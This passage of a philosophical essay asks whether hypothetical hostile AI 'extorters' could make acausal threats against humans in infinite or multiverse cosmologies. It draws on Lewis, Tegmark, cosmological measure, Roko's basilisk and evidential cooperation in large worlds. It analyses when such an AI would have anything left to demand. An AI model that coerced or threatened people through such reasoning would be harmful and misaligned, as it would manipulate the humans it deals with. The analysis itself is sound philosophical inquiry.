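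Lewis therefore turned to a principle of recombination. For any two things from any worlds, some world contains duplicates of both, side by side. If dragons and unicorns are each possible, for example, some world has a dragon next to a unicorn. Likewise, for any two separate things in one world, another world contains a duplicate of the first and no duplicate of the second. This principle is not trivial, and it readily implies that some world contains a hostile AI, because such an AI is an unusual arrangement of ordinary parts.

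Rearrangement doesn't yield everything, though. Rearranging three-dimensional things never produces a fourth dimension, nor does rearranging familiar properties produce an unfamiliar one. Lewis saw that he needed further principles, but Bricker notes that he never formulated them. John Divers and Joseph Melia later argued that no set of principles available to him would be enough. Wilson replies that their argument equivocates between two requirements, one unfairly strict and the other too weak to support their conclusion.

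### Three standards of possibility

The multiverses contain different agents because they use different standards of possibility. An agent is physically possible if the laws of this universe allow it, and computable if some program would produce its behaviour, given enough time and memory. It is logically possible if its description involves no contradiction. For each of the first two standards, the table below includes an extorter that fails it but meets the next one.

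| Standard | An extorter that meets it | An extorter that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | A hostile AI running on a large but ordinary computer | One that needs more memory than an observable universe can hold |
| Computable | The AI with the oversized memory | One that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
| Logically possible | The AI that can tell which programs stop | One that correctly predicts a target who learns the prediction and always does the opposite |

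Level IV goes beyond the physically possible agents of infinite space and quantum branches. It contains all the computable ones, and also some that are not computable, unless one restricts it to computable structures. Lewis's worlds go at least as far. (His standard is metaphysical possibility, which many philosophers consider slightly stricter than freedom from contradiction.)

The larger the supposed population of agents, the weaker the evidence that it exists. An ordinary hostile AI could exist somewhere if the universe is large, varied and of the familiar kind. But the existence of an extorter with superhuman powers of the sort in the second or third row depends on a theory for which nobody has any direct evidence.

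### What the extorter has to be able to do

Some extorters don't exist even if all of these theories are true. An extorter that rules *everything* may be possible on its own, but two of them can't both exist. Lewis's worlds could contain two extorters that each rule their own world, but then neither would rule everything. Plenitude means that every kind of local situation exists, but whether an extorter rules everything depends on the whole of reality.

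Whether an agent has hostile aims is a local property, because it depends only on how the agent is built. No law of physics prevents a computer from running a program with a hostile goal, so if powerful AI is physically possible, a universe that is infinite and varied enough contains powerful AIs that are malicious.

To make an acausal threat, the extorter must also correctly predict what a particular target will do and punish the target *because* of that prediction. In the earlier example, Egbert wants Tom to buy some books. A full enough multiverse contains some Egbert whose mental model of a New Yorker matches Tom in every detail. It also contains Egberts who imagine someone more stubborn than Tom, more timid, or fonder of science fiction.

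Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of a certain length. At least one of its books accurately describes what Tom will do next year, but countless others describe it falsely, and a reader who knows nothing else about Tom can't tell which to believe. An Egbert whose model matches Tom by luck is like someone who has picked up an accurate book. His model would have been the same if Tom had been a different sort of person, so nothing about how Tom makes decisions could bring about or prevent the punishment.

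If Egbert is physically possible, he could not do better by working through every possible person. Tegmark's estimate implies something like 10^(10^29) arrangements of matter in a space the size of a person, while the whole history of an observable universe has at most about 10^244 cells in which to compute anything. So Egbert would have to guess which people are worth modelling. A computable but physically impossible Egbert faces no such limit, which is one reason the standard of possibility matters so much here.

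The most credible predictor in an infinite universe is an AI that arises on a duplicate of Earth some time after a duplicate of Tom has lived there. It can study that Tom's letters and shopping, as Bob might study Alice's, so its prediction depends on what he is like. The two Toms are exactly alike until they decide, so whatever the AI correctly infers about how its own Tom decides also holds for the Tom here. But its evidence is about its own Tom, and any simulation it builds would be based on that Tom's records. Knobe and colleagues write that an infinite universe implies that whatever could happen to a person happens to some duplicate of that person, though this doesn't imply that it happens to the person himself.

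No physically possible predictor would be infallible, because Tom's choice may depend on a quantum event in his brain, but the predictor in Newcomb's puzzle needs to be only slightly better than chance. The extorter does need a connection between its prediction and the way Tom decides, and plenitude doesn't guarantee one. Recombination even counts against it, because for any world in which an extorter predicts Tom's choice correctly, there is another in which a duplicate of that extorter makes the same prediction alongside a man who does the opposite.

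## How much of the universe an agent occupies

Even if a large universe contains every possible extorter, some could be far more common than others, and an agent with plans for the universe would presumably prefer to be common. The argument that the extorter has nothing left to demand leaves out this preference because it treats existence as all-or-nothing.

"More common" is hard to define in an infinite universe, which may contain infinitely many planets with an extorter and infinitely many without. Physicists and philosophers therefore replace the count with a measure, a weight for how much of reality a world, an agent or an experience makes up. They disagree about where the weights come from, and an extorter might be able to demand a great deal on one account and almost nothing on another.

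### Evidence in a Big World

Scientists need such weights whether or not they have ever heard of acausal threats, as Bostrom's puzzle about the cosmic background radiation shows. Let T be the theory that the radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, B the claim that we live in a Big World, and E the fact that somebody observes 2.7 kelvin. By Bayes's theorem,

P(T | E & B) = P(E | T & B) × P(T | B) / P(E | B).

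In a Big World (B), somebody observes 2.7 kelvin (E) whatever the true temperature is, so P(E | T & B) and P(E | B) are both about 1. The observation therefore doesn't make T, the theory that the temperature is 2.7 kelvin, any more probable, and the same reasoning would make observation useless in every other science.

Bostrom escapes this conclusion with his self-sampling assumption, which says that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class. In his illustration, God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Somebody has a black beard in both cases, so that fact alone favours neither result. But a randomly chosen person has a two-thirds chance of having a black beard on heads and a one-third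 chance on tails. Anyone who discovers that they have a black beard should therefore put the probability of heads at two-thirds.

The assumption relies on fractions of observers. Bostrom explicitly sets aside the complications of infinity by supposing that the number of observers is finite, though enormous, so that these fractions are well defined. Someone who argues that the extorter must exist somewhere usually can't suppose this, because the argument normally starts from an infinite universe.

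### Counting up to a cut-off

The most intuitive measure is frequency, the fraction of planets that have an extorter. Guth explains the problem with it in *Eternal inflation and its implications* by asking what fraction of the positive whole numbers are odd. If we list them in the usual order and stop after the first N, the fraction approaches 1/2 as N grows. But if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the fraction approaches 2/3, even though every number still appears exactly once.

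Reordering changes the share for planets too. If a list puts 99 ordinary planets before each planet with an extorter, the extorter's share is 1%. Listing the same planets with nine ordinary ones before each planet with an extorter makes its share 10%.

In ordinary infinite space, the order of counting rarely matters. If extorters appear at random with the same average density everywhere, we can count them inside a sphere and let the sphere grow, and the fraction will almost certainly approach the same value wherever we put the centre. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) describes a parallel case in which all real numbers outside a set of measure zero have exactly half zeros and half ones in binary, provided that we take the digits in order. Space also has a natural order, from near to far, so only a contrived order gives a different answer.

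Endless inflation produces infinitely many "pocket universes", Guth's name for the places where inflation has ended, and they have no natural order. No signal can travel from the formation of one to the formation of another, so under relativity observers can disagree about which formed first. A physicist can define a time that applies everywhere, count everything up to a cut-off, and then move the cut-off later and later. But there are many ways to define such a time, and they give different fractions. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

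Some of the simplest measures give absurd results. Under the one Guth examines, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of e^(10^37) every second, so at any moment nearly all of them are extremely young. Universes just old enough for a civilisation like ours outnumber those even one second older by the same factor. This would imply that almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours. Guth takes this as a sign that the measure is wrong. An extorter that adopted it anyway would have a very strong incentive to come into existence earlier, because doing so one second sooner would multiply its share of the universe by e^(10^37).

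Other cut-offs err in the opposite direction. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen 2026) explains that after the stars have burned out and the black holes have evaporated, accelerating expansion leaves empty space with a tiny temperature. Extremely rarely, a random fluctuation in that space produces a brain with false memories of life on a planet. That era may never end, so by the simplest count these "Boltzmann brains" outnumber people who evolved.

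A fluctuation could presumably also assemble a small hostile AI. If most extorters in the count were accidental, compliance would hardly change the extorter's share of the universe, because nobody builds a fluctuation. The argument that the extorter has nothing left to demand would then be nearly right. But the same count implies that we are probably fluctuations ourselves, so cosmologists have good reason to reject it. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) concludes that a method that fails this badly on one question can't be trusted on any other.

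Nobody has found a measure that most cosmologists accept:

- *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) asks for measures that don't change their verdict from one second to the next without a reason. In the few cases where any measure meets its axioms, that measure turns out to be unacceptable for some other reason.
- Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, proposes assigning the weights to whole trajectories through the inflating universe instead of to places in it. The price is that some questions about probability have no answer.
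- *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) concludes that, strictly speaking, inflation makes no testable predictions until someone solves the problem.
- *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) finds that the problem may arise even if inflation ends everywhere and the universe is finite.

*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic. It says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, even though the problem is not fully solved. That may well be true for the comparison it makes, in which a finite patch of one kind of universe contains infinitely many patches of two other kinds. But similar conclusions are much less useful for working out whether an extorter's share is 1% or 1.1%.

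### Quantum weight

The many-worlds interpretation supplies the weights, so nobody has to choose an order. The quantum state assigns a complex number c to each branch. The weight of the branch is |c|², and the weights of all branches add up to 1.

These weights differ from a count of branches. Janssen uses the example of a coin with a 39% chance of tails and a 61% chance of heads. If the toss were a quantum event with one branch for each result, counting branches would give each result 50%. In most of the 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, about 500 tosses land tails, but nearly all of the weight belongs to sequences with roughly 390 tails. Real experimenters would get about 390, so if many worlds is true, we can predict what people see from the weights but not from a count of branches.

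The argument that an extorter has nothing left to demand depends on a separate question, whether an agent must also *care* about weight. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace claim to have proved that a rational agent who expects the world to branch will maximise average utility, with each branch counting in proportion to its weight. If they are right, an extorter satisfied to exist in one branch, however light, is irrational.

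*Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* objects that their proof rests on a misconception about human values that it attributes to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *One world versus many*, Kent (2013) objects that some coherent strategies break Wallace's axioms, so the axioms can't define rationality. Kent also constructs simple many-worlds models in which the weights exist but play no part in rational choice or in testing theories, and argues that these two roles are logically separate.

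His second point limits what we can infer from Bostrom's puzzle. An extorter could use weights to work out what its universe is like, as any scientist in a Big World must, and then ignore them when deciding what to want. Kent rejects the many-worlds interpretation, so he is unlikely to offer this as a defence of anything that depends on it. But if his criticism of Wallace is correct, an extorter that wants only to exist in some branch is unusual but isn't necessarily making a mistake.

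### Weight by description length

Quantum weights don't apply to Tegmark's mathematical structures or Lewis's possible worlds, because these are not branches of one quantum state. Equal weights can't add up to 1 across infinitely many worlds, because the total would be infinite if each weight were positive and zero if each were zero. The usual solution, which Scott Alexander describes in his Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, is to order the worlds from simplest to most complex and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

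A more precise version describes each world by a computer program that generates it, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^(−n). This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a world that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of its weight.

On this account, an extorter can be very complicated and still have significant weight, because the program has to specify only the world. A short set of laws may allow life to evolve and build machines, and some of those machines may be extorters even though the program contains no description of them. A program that inserted a ready-made extorter into an otherwise empty world would need many more bits. Most of the extorter's weight would then probably come from worlds in which somebody built it, so that weight would depend at least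 partly on what builders decide.

Weighing an agent rather than a world means also counting the bits needed to locate the agent within that world. Picking out one planet among a million takes about 20 bits, so an extorter on one particular planet gets about a millionth of its world's weight, which is also what a simple count of planets would give.

The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the language the programs are written in, and no language is neutral. Alexander imagines one in which the single bit "1" describes the whole Harry Potter universe, which would give that universe one of the largest weights. Switching languages can change a world's weight only by a limited factor, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other. But a 100-bit translator allows a factor of up to 2^100, which is more than 10^30. The Harry Potter language seems a ridiculous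 choice, but nobody has explained why in a way that settles which language to use.

### Measure as how much one cares

Perhaps there is no fact for the weights to get right. Wei Dai considered this possibility in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), a LessWrong post that compares four readings of the weights we assign to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
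- All of them are real, and the weights are an observer's beliefs about which one he is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, as if each contained a certain amount of "reality fluid".
- All of them are real, and the weights are how much an agent cares about each.

Dai finds something arbitrary in every reading. The weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, but any choice of weights contains information, even if only the choice of a programming language. He leans towards reading the weights as degrees of caring, partly because an agent's values, unlike its beliefs, are allowed to be arbitrary. Many others on LessWrong appear to agree, according to *What does probability really mean*, a later post whose author has reservations.

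In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) describes a bet whose value depends on how much weight an agent gives each universe. There are two universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1, and they are identical until an experiment gives a different result in each. Someone can bet $10 at even odds on the result in A. The bettor wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B, so the average, weighted by measure, is a gain of $8. An agent that gave both universes the same weight would see no advantage in betting. If measure is a matter of how much an agent cares about each universe, this agent cares more about B than most of us would, but it isn't wrong about anything.

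A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* took the idea almost as far as the argument about demands requires, asking why an agent should bother with worlds that are hard to improve when there are already "infinitely many where I win easily or by default". Someone replied by asking whether a watertight proof that all worlds are real would lead the commenter to put all his money into lottery tickets. The commenter conceded the point. Most people's behaviour suggests that they already give little weight to the worlds in which wishful thinking works.

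An extorter need not resemble people in this respect. If measure is just how much an agent cares about each world, an AI could care only about worlds where it is already abundant, though nothing makes this likely. Such an AI would have no reason to demand more.

### From 1% to 1.1%

An extorter that already exists somewhere can still want to exist in more worlds. As an invented example, consider only the worlds where people could build a particular extorter and could also work out its threat. Suppose the extorter arises in 1% of these worlds if targets generally refuse, and in 1.1% if they generally comply. These percentages are meaningful only given a measure over the worlds, and the example assumes we have agreed on one.

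The extorter exists whether or not its target complies. If it only wants to exist somewhere, compliance gains it nothing. If it wants to exist in as large a share of the relevant worlds as possible, compliance raises that share from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of a tenth. An extorter that wants to exist in order to get paperclips gains just as much, because it gets paperclips in those additional worlds.

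*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* relies on this reasoning. Its extorter adopts a policy of punishment only if the resulting gain in "the proportion of the mathematical universe in which it existed" makes up for the policy's disadvantages. If such an agent learns that it exists elsewhere, it learns only that this proportion is above zero, which it probably already assumed.

However, the gain can be much smaller when measured across all worlds, not just the relevant ones. Suppose the relevant worlds make up only a billionth of everything, and AIs with the same goal also arise in 1% of all other worlds, where nobody has thought of the threat. Compliance then increases such AIs' share of everything by a trillionth, or about one part in ten billion of what they already had. The extorter still gains something from compliance, though perhaps not enough to make a threat worthwhile.

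How much a single target adds to the extorter's share depends on how we define measure. If measure is the frequency of planets in infinite space, one more planet with an extorter doesn't change the share, just as crossing one number off the list of whole numbers doesn't change the fraction that are odd. The increase from 1% to 1.1% requires infinitely many targets to comply. An individual target contributes to it only if correlated decisions count, so that by complying he in effect decides for his duplicates too. Under causal decision theory he adds nothing. If measure is instead quantum weight, or depends on description length, a single branch or world has a weight above zero, so one target could slightly increase the extorter's share even without his duplicates.

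If no individual target's response makes a difference to the extorter's share of the universe, that matters less to the extorter than to the target. The extorter chooses a policy for dealing with targets in general, and its share rises if enough of them respond. How much a target should care about the extorter's share, or his own, is a general question about choice in Big Worlds.

### Objections to comparing shares

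A defender of the argument that nothing is left to demand could reply that 1% and 1.1% of an infinite universe are the same amount. Mathematicians treat two infinite sets as the same size if their members can be paired one to one, and in an infinite list of worlds, those with extorters can be paired with those without. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses an argument of this kind against Tegmark's multiverse, in a passage that Alexander reproduces. In his example, there are infinitely many galaxies, each with ten billion people who perceive the world correctly and one who is deceived. Moving only the deceived people could put 100 trillion of them in every galaxy, so according to Bentham's Bulldog, it makes no sense to say that deceived people are outnumbered.

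Alexander answers that this argument proves too much. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people are the richest on their planet and infinitely many are not. If only pairing mattered, the best we could say is that anyone's chance of being the richest is one-half. The same would go for being the tallest, the ugliest, and so on. The chance of holding none of ten such titles would then be only about one in 1,000, yet nearly everybody holds none. I think this is a good reply. It shows that anyone who believes in an infinite universe and still uses probabilities needs some measure besides the size of sets, but it doesn't show which one.

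There may also be no fact about which measure is correct. That would undermine many claims about how common extorters are, but an AI could still have the definite goal of increasing its share according to a particular measure, just as a figure skater can try to get the highest score even if the judges' standards are partly arbitrary. The measure's arbitrariness would make it harder to show that the extorter is making a mistake, but it wouldn't mean that the extorter is already satisfied.

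The lack of an agreed measure makes it harder for a target to work out what the extorter wants. He has to guess which measure it uses, and then whether complying would raise or lower its share. An extorter that weighed universes by Guth's youth-dominated cut-off would care almost only about speed, while one that counted Boltzmann fluctuations would barely care what the target did. Two extorters that both want "a larger share" might therefore make incompatible demands, and whether those demands cancel depends on their weights.

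### Goals that leave nothing to demand

The argument is sound for some goals, and the invented percentages show which:

| The extorter's goal | If targets refuse | If targets comply | Anything left to demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To exist somewhere | It exists | It exists | No |
| To have as many copies as possible | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | No |
| To exist in at least 0.5% of relevant worlds | 1% | 1.1% | No |
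| To exist in as many relevant worlds as possible, by measure | 1% | 1.1% | Yes, 0.1 points |
| To make paperclips in as many relevant worlds as possible, by measure | 1% | 1.1% | Yes, 0.1 points |

An extorter that wants only a 0.5% share cares about its share and can still have enough. But it is satisfied only because it already gets more than that when its targets refuse. If it wanted 1.05%, compliance would make the difference between failure and success, so it would have a stronger reason to make threats than an extorter that always wants a little more. Diminishing returns are not enough to satisfy an extorter, as long as it values every increase in its share.

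An extorter might instead care only about its own world. Once it exists there, it doesn't care what share of the other worlds it occupies, so it has no further existence to demand. This argument is sound for that agent, but it would work equally well if the extorter's world were the only one, so it doesn't depend on the Big World.

The argument also assumes that the extorter judges its options after it has come into existence. An extorter that follows something like functional decision theory may instead choose the policy that would have been best, given that targets predict its choice, and count cases where nobody ends up building it. The 1% and 1.1% can then be the chances that its own world ever contains it, and it would prefer the higher chance. So an extorter that cares only about its own world may still have something to demand, unless it takes its existence as given, in which case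 it has nothing left to demand.

A single instance would satisfy some goals. For example, an AI might want only that somebody, somewhere, proves a certain theorem. In a Big World somebody does, so this AI would have no reason to threaten anyone. Most goals that make people fear a powerful AI are different, because they concern how much of something there is, as with paperclips, or what happens in a particular place, as with Egbert and his books.

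## Whether a choice matters if every outcome happens somewhere

Egbert's goals determine whether he has anything left to demand, but Tom still has to decide what to do. The argument that nothing is left to change relies on the premise that nobody has a reason to act for the sake of an outcome that happens somewhere anyway.

Philosophers have debated since 1974 whether a choice matters if every outcome happens somewhere. The debate, which is unrelated to threats, began as an objection to David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. The usual example is the choice of whether to save a drowning child.

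### Adams's objection and Lewis's reply

The philosopher Robert Adams made the objection in about a paragraph of his paper *Theories of Actuality*. He asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur in some other possible world anyway. Here is his argument spelled out, with the premise that Lewis rejects in italics:

1. Every possible evil occurs in some world, and so does every possible good.
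2. It is not a contingent matter which worlds exist, so no act can add an evil to the whole or remove one.
3. *The reason to prevent an evil is that there will then be less evil in the whole.*
4. Therefore nobody has a reason to prevent any evil.

Adams doubted that Lewis could give an ethically satisfying answer and counted this against the theory. Anyone who wants to reassure Tom this way has to accept the conclusion instead, or at least find a way to accept it for threats but not for drowning children.

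Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, replied that Adams had misdescribed what people want. Someone who wants to live wants to stay alive themselves, and other people's survival elsewhere doesn't satisfy that want. Lewis thought it futile to want the entire system of worlds to be different, because it couldn't be. Many people just like the chooser will decide each way, so the decision makes no difference to reality as a whole, but it still matters to the chooser. He wrote of the evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils." He admitted that this leaves a problem for an especially pure kind of utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good regardless of where it occurs and who gets it.

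Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, accepts the reply for self-interest, since people who enter a lottery know that somebody will win and still want to be the winner. But he finds it odd for morality. The view that we are responsible only for our own is contested, for example in debates about poverty abroad, and a theory of possibility shouldn't depend on it.

Lewis's reply needn't be selfish, though. A bystander can want *this* child to live, for the child's own sake. That want is also about a particular person, so a rescue in another world doesn't satisfy it.

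In a philosophy forum post, *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, sordavie (2004) objected that Lewis can't treat other worlds as irrelevant to our choices. On a common analysis that builds on Lewis's own work, an act causes a death if the death doesn't happen in the closest world where the act doesn't happen. Anyone who wants to avoid causing a death must therefore take an interest in other worlds. But someone can be interested in other worlds as a source of information without caring about what happens in them for its own sake, just as a driver may want to know what happened to other cars on an icy bend only to find out what hers is likely to do.

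### Roz and the drowning child

In *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), Mark Heller developed Adams's objection with a case that Cresswell quotes. Righty is drowning. Roz is the only person who can save her, and could easily row out to her. Heller thinks it obvious that Roz must do so, and that any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

He then adds a distant planet where Lisa is the only person who can save another drowning child, Lefty. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states before they decide. In each brain, a decision to save the child would begin with one electron going into the "spin-up" state, and a law of nature ensures that the two electrons always have opposite spins. So if Roz saves Righty, Lisa lets Lefty drown, and if Roz does nothing, Lisa saves Lefty. Because exactly one child lives either way, Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation. On his reading,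 Lewis's worlds always put everyone in this position, because someone somewhere does whatever good a person fails to do.

Cresswell answers with an account of obligation, taken from Fred Feldman, that leaves open what worlds are. Roz ought to save Righty if, among the worlds open to her, one where she does so is better than any where she doesn't. Other things being equal, a world in which Righty lives is better than one in which she drowns, so Roz ought to row out. Because the account compares single worlds and doesn't use the total across all of them, the result is the same whether the other worlds are concrete universes or abstract descriptions.

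Cresswell also argues that Heller misreads what Lewis means by another world. For Lewis, "someone like Roz saves the child in another world" means only that Roz could have saved her. So "if Roz doesn't save Righty, her counterpart will" means "if Roz doesn't save Righty, she could have". This doesn't excuse Roz, because she deserves blame for failing to save a child she could have saved. If no counterpart saved the child, Roz couldn't have saved her.

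Cresswell argues that philosophers who think the other worlds are merely abstract face nearly the same problem. Suppose it isn't raining and Roz has no blanket, but if it were raining, she ought to fetch one for the child. For any rainy world where she fails to fetch one, there is an equally real world where another Roz does. If that excused the Roz who failed, nobody could truthfully say what Roz ought to do in the rain. A critic might answer that abstract children don't get wet, but Cresswell responds that the inhabitants of any world are as concrete from that world's point of view as we are from ours.

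All this defends Lewis's view, but it doesn't help with an infinite physical universe. Cresswell grants that if separate parts of the *actual* world realised every possibility, this would be a fact about the world, with exactly the moral consequences that Heller draws. Infinite space with varied contents comes close to this. A distant duplicate of Roz is a person in the same universe, not merely a way things could have been, and the child in front of her may drown. Lewis's remark about the evils of other worlds doesn't apply to her either, because he counts everything at any distance from us as part of our world.

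### Adding one survivor to infinitely many

Knobe and colleagues, who described the physics, also considered its implications for ethics. In the universe they describe, infinitely many duplicates of Roz save the child and infinitely many let her drown, whatever Roz does here. This resembles Adams's objection, except that Roz can add a survivor to the universe. Doing so still doesn't increase the total number of survivors, because that number is already infinite.

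Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) considers a universe that contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Such a universe contains infinite amounts of good and bad, and under the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes neither. Under a theory on which people should maximise total value, no act with finite effects is then better than any other. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis", and he thinks that theories that add up value must be given up unless the problem can be solved.

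Total welfare may be undefined. Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many others each have −1. If we add them in the order +2, −1, +2, −1, and so on, the sum grows without limit. If we put three −1s after each +2, it falls without limit, and if we put two, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever.

One way to avoid the paralysis is to compare outcomes person by person. If two outcomes contain the same people, and the first is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then the first is better. Righty lives in one outcome and dies in the other. If we ignore the effects on her family and the inconvenience to Roz of getting her clothes wet, everybody else in the universe fares the same in both. So Roz should save Righty, even though neither outcome has a larger total.

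Anyone who argues that nothing is left to change must reject this principle. They could instead accept a matching principle, on which two outcomes are equally good if we can pair the people in one with the people in the other, one to one, so that both members of each pair have the same welfare. The rescue would then achieve nothing, because infinitely many children survive and infinitely many drown either way.

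But the matching principle has results that almost nobody could accept. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, including the negative ones, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everybody's welfare rises by one, person 5 has what person 6 used to have, person 6 has what person 7 used to have, and so on in both directions, so each level still has exactly one person at it. The matching principle implies that this is no improvement, although every person is better off. It also implies that things would be no worse if everybody lost a million. Since the principle implies that a benefit to everyone is no improvement, the fact that it implies the same about a benefit to Righty isn't much of a reason to let her drown.

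Bostrom also discusses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of ordinary numbers in which an infinite quantity plus one is larger than the original quantity. Using them, the rescue increases the total value, but we have to make some arbitrary choices about how to add people up. Those choices matter in many cases but not in Roz's, because her two options differ by one child's life whatever order we add in.

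The many-worlds interpretation seems to raise the same problem. Pruss (2021) argues in a blog post that on this interpretation "total reality is the same" whatever anyone does, and that preventing an evil only changes which branch one inhabits. He concludes that the interpretation destroys the part of ethics that depends on consequences. At most it leaves principles about an agent's own conduct, and even those may be weakened, depending on which people in later branches count as the agent.

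Pruss's conclusion is plausible if Roz decides by something like a quantum coin toss, since each result then occurs in some branches however good her character is. But her reasoning may make it nearly certain that she rows out, in which case Righty survives in branches that have nearly all the weight. If her reasoning had led her to stay on the shore, Righty would have drowned in branches that have nearly all the weight, and the physical state of the whole multiverse would have been different. The laws and starting conditions may determine that state completely, but they do so partly through Roz's reasoning.

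### Deciding along with one's duplicates

The comparison person by person held everyone else's decision constant. For Roz's exact duplicates, this may be the wrong thing to do.

Suppose that Roz and her duplicates are identical until they begin to think about the child, and that their reasoning nearly always leads them to the same conclusion. If they conclude that the child's life matters, 99.9% of them row out (the figures here are invented), and a rare misfire in the brain stops the rest. If they conclude that it doesn't matter because some copy will save a child anyway, only 5% row out, perhaps from habit. So 0.1% of the children drown in the first case, and 95% drown in the second.

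The argument for doing nothing is right that infinitely many children survive in both cases. But if Roz leaves the rescue to her duplicates, they make the same choice and leave it to her.

Heller's linked electrons make Lisa do what Roz doesn't do, so Roz's inaction is a sign that somebody else is saving a child. If Roz instead has exact duplicates, her inaction is a sign that other children are drowning too. Cosmologists have given no reason to expect distant people to make up for one another's failures.

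Under causal decision theory, Roz still counts only one rescue. Under evidential and functional decision theory, she can also count her duplicates' rescues in some way, which strengthens the case for rowing out but complicates the calculation. If rowing out ruins her coat, she in effect saves infinitely many children and ruins infinitely many coats, and those numbers are equal in the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes. She should presumably compare one child with one coat for each duplicate, but this requires a further principle, which is harder to apply when the agents are not all alike.

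Because Tom's decision is correlated with those of his duplicates, he buys the books in almost every region where a duplicate faces the same choice, or in almost none. If Egbert's treatment of the puppies depends on how Tom decides, far more puppies may be at stake than in a small universe. Far more money is also at stake, and extorters would gain more from a habit of giving in. Multiplying every gain and loss by the same number doesn't change which option is better, so the size of the universe on its own favours neither compliance nor refusal. It can change which option is better if Tom cares about puppies everywhere but only about his own money.

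### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

People who accept reasoning from correlated decisions have mostly used it to argue for cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 that humans could benefit by cooperating with similar agents in unreachable parts of a large universe. The idea, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, combines a prisoner's dilemma between near-copies with a cosmology in which a great many near-copies exist. It usually differs from acausal trade in that the agents don't need to simulate one another, because each treats its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents cooperate.

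Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the idea with game theory. There are n players in separate universes, and each has a type that represents its values and its situation. Given a strategy for every type, a player of type t has the expected utility

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability that another player has type t′, and the sum covers every type, including t. The first term, u(t, t), is the utility the player produces for itself, and everything after the plus sign comes from other players. If n is large, the player can practically ignore the first term.

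Suppose one civilisation values puppies, and every other civilisation is equally likely to value puppies or paperclips. Each can produce 10 units of what it values, or compromise and produce 8 units each of puppies and paperclips. With a million others, the puppy-loving civilisation can expect 5,000,010 units of puppies if nobody compromises (10 at home and 5 million elsewhere), and 8,000,008 if everybody does (8 at home and 8 million elsewhere). It gives up 2 units at home and gains 3 million elsewhere. With only one other civilisation, it would still give up 2 units, but the expected gain elsewhere would be 3.

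A real decision would fall far short of settling what a million other civilisations do. Suppose that by compromising, one civilisation raises the probability that each of the others does so by only 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is still about 3,000 units, for a loss of 2. But other puppy-lovers who compromise produce 8 units instead of 10, which is a loss for puppies. If the decision has more than about four times as much bearing on the other puppy-lovers as on the paperclip-makers, compromising does more harm than good.

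The scheme also requires a player to care about what happens in universes it will never see, because its partners can act only in those universes, and to think that agents with different values exist. Treutlein shows that no trade is possible if players are certain that all the others share their type. In an example where utility grows with the square root of the resources invested, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability a player assigns to the other type, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. The most serious uncertainty is probably how closely, if at all, a human decision is related to an alien one.

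Even so, this result counts against the idea that a large universe makes choices matter less, because if decisions correlate, the part of the formula that depends on other players grows in proportion to their number.

Treutlein's model also leaves some room for threats. A bargaining theory has to specify what happens if the parties reach no agreement, and one possibility is that each party chooses its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the resulting deal can be worse than the outcome if everyone had pursued their own values. He thinks coercion should be irrelevant to this kind of cooperation, because nobody makes an explicit threat, but says it might matter for the same reason that bargaining does.

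### Lewis's reply and Newcomb's puzzle

If Lewis is right that choices matter even though every outcome occurs in some world, the argument that nothing is left to change fails. But his reply seems to give Tom another defence. If the evils in other worlds aren't Tom's, then whatever happens to Egbert's puppies isn't Tom's either. Egbert lives in another universe, where Tom can't cause anything, so Tom could look after his own surroundings and ignore Egbert.

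Alice couldn't use this defence against Bob. He will exist on her own planet after her death, and her decision about the money may help to cause what he does there.

For Tom, the defence depends on whether causal influence is the only kind that matters. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, shows this by giving the bystander a single counterpart who always does the opposite. In Roz's case the possibilities are:

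| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves Righty | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| Roz lets Righty drown | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

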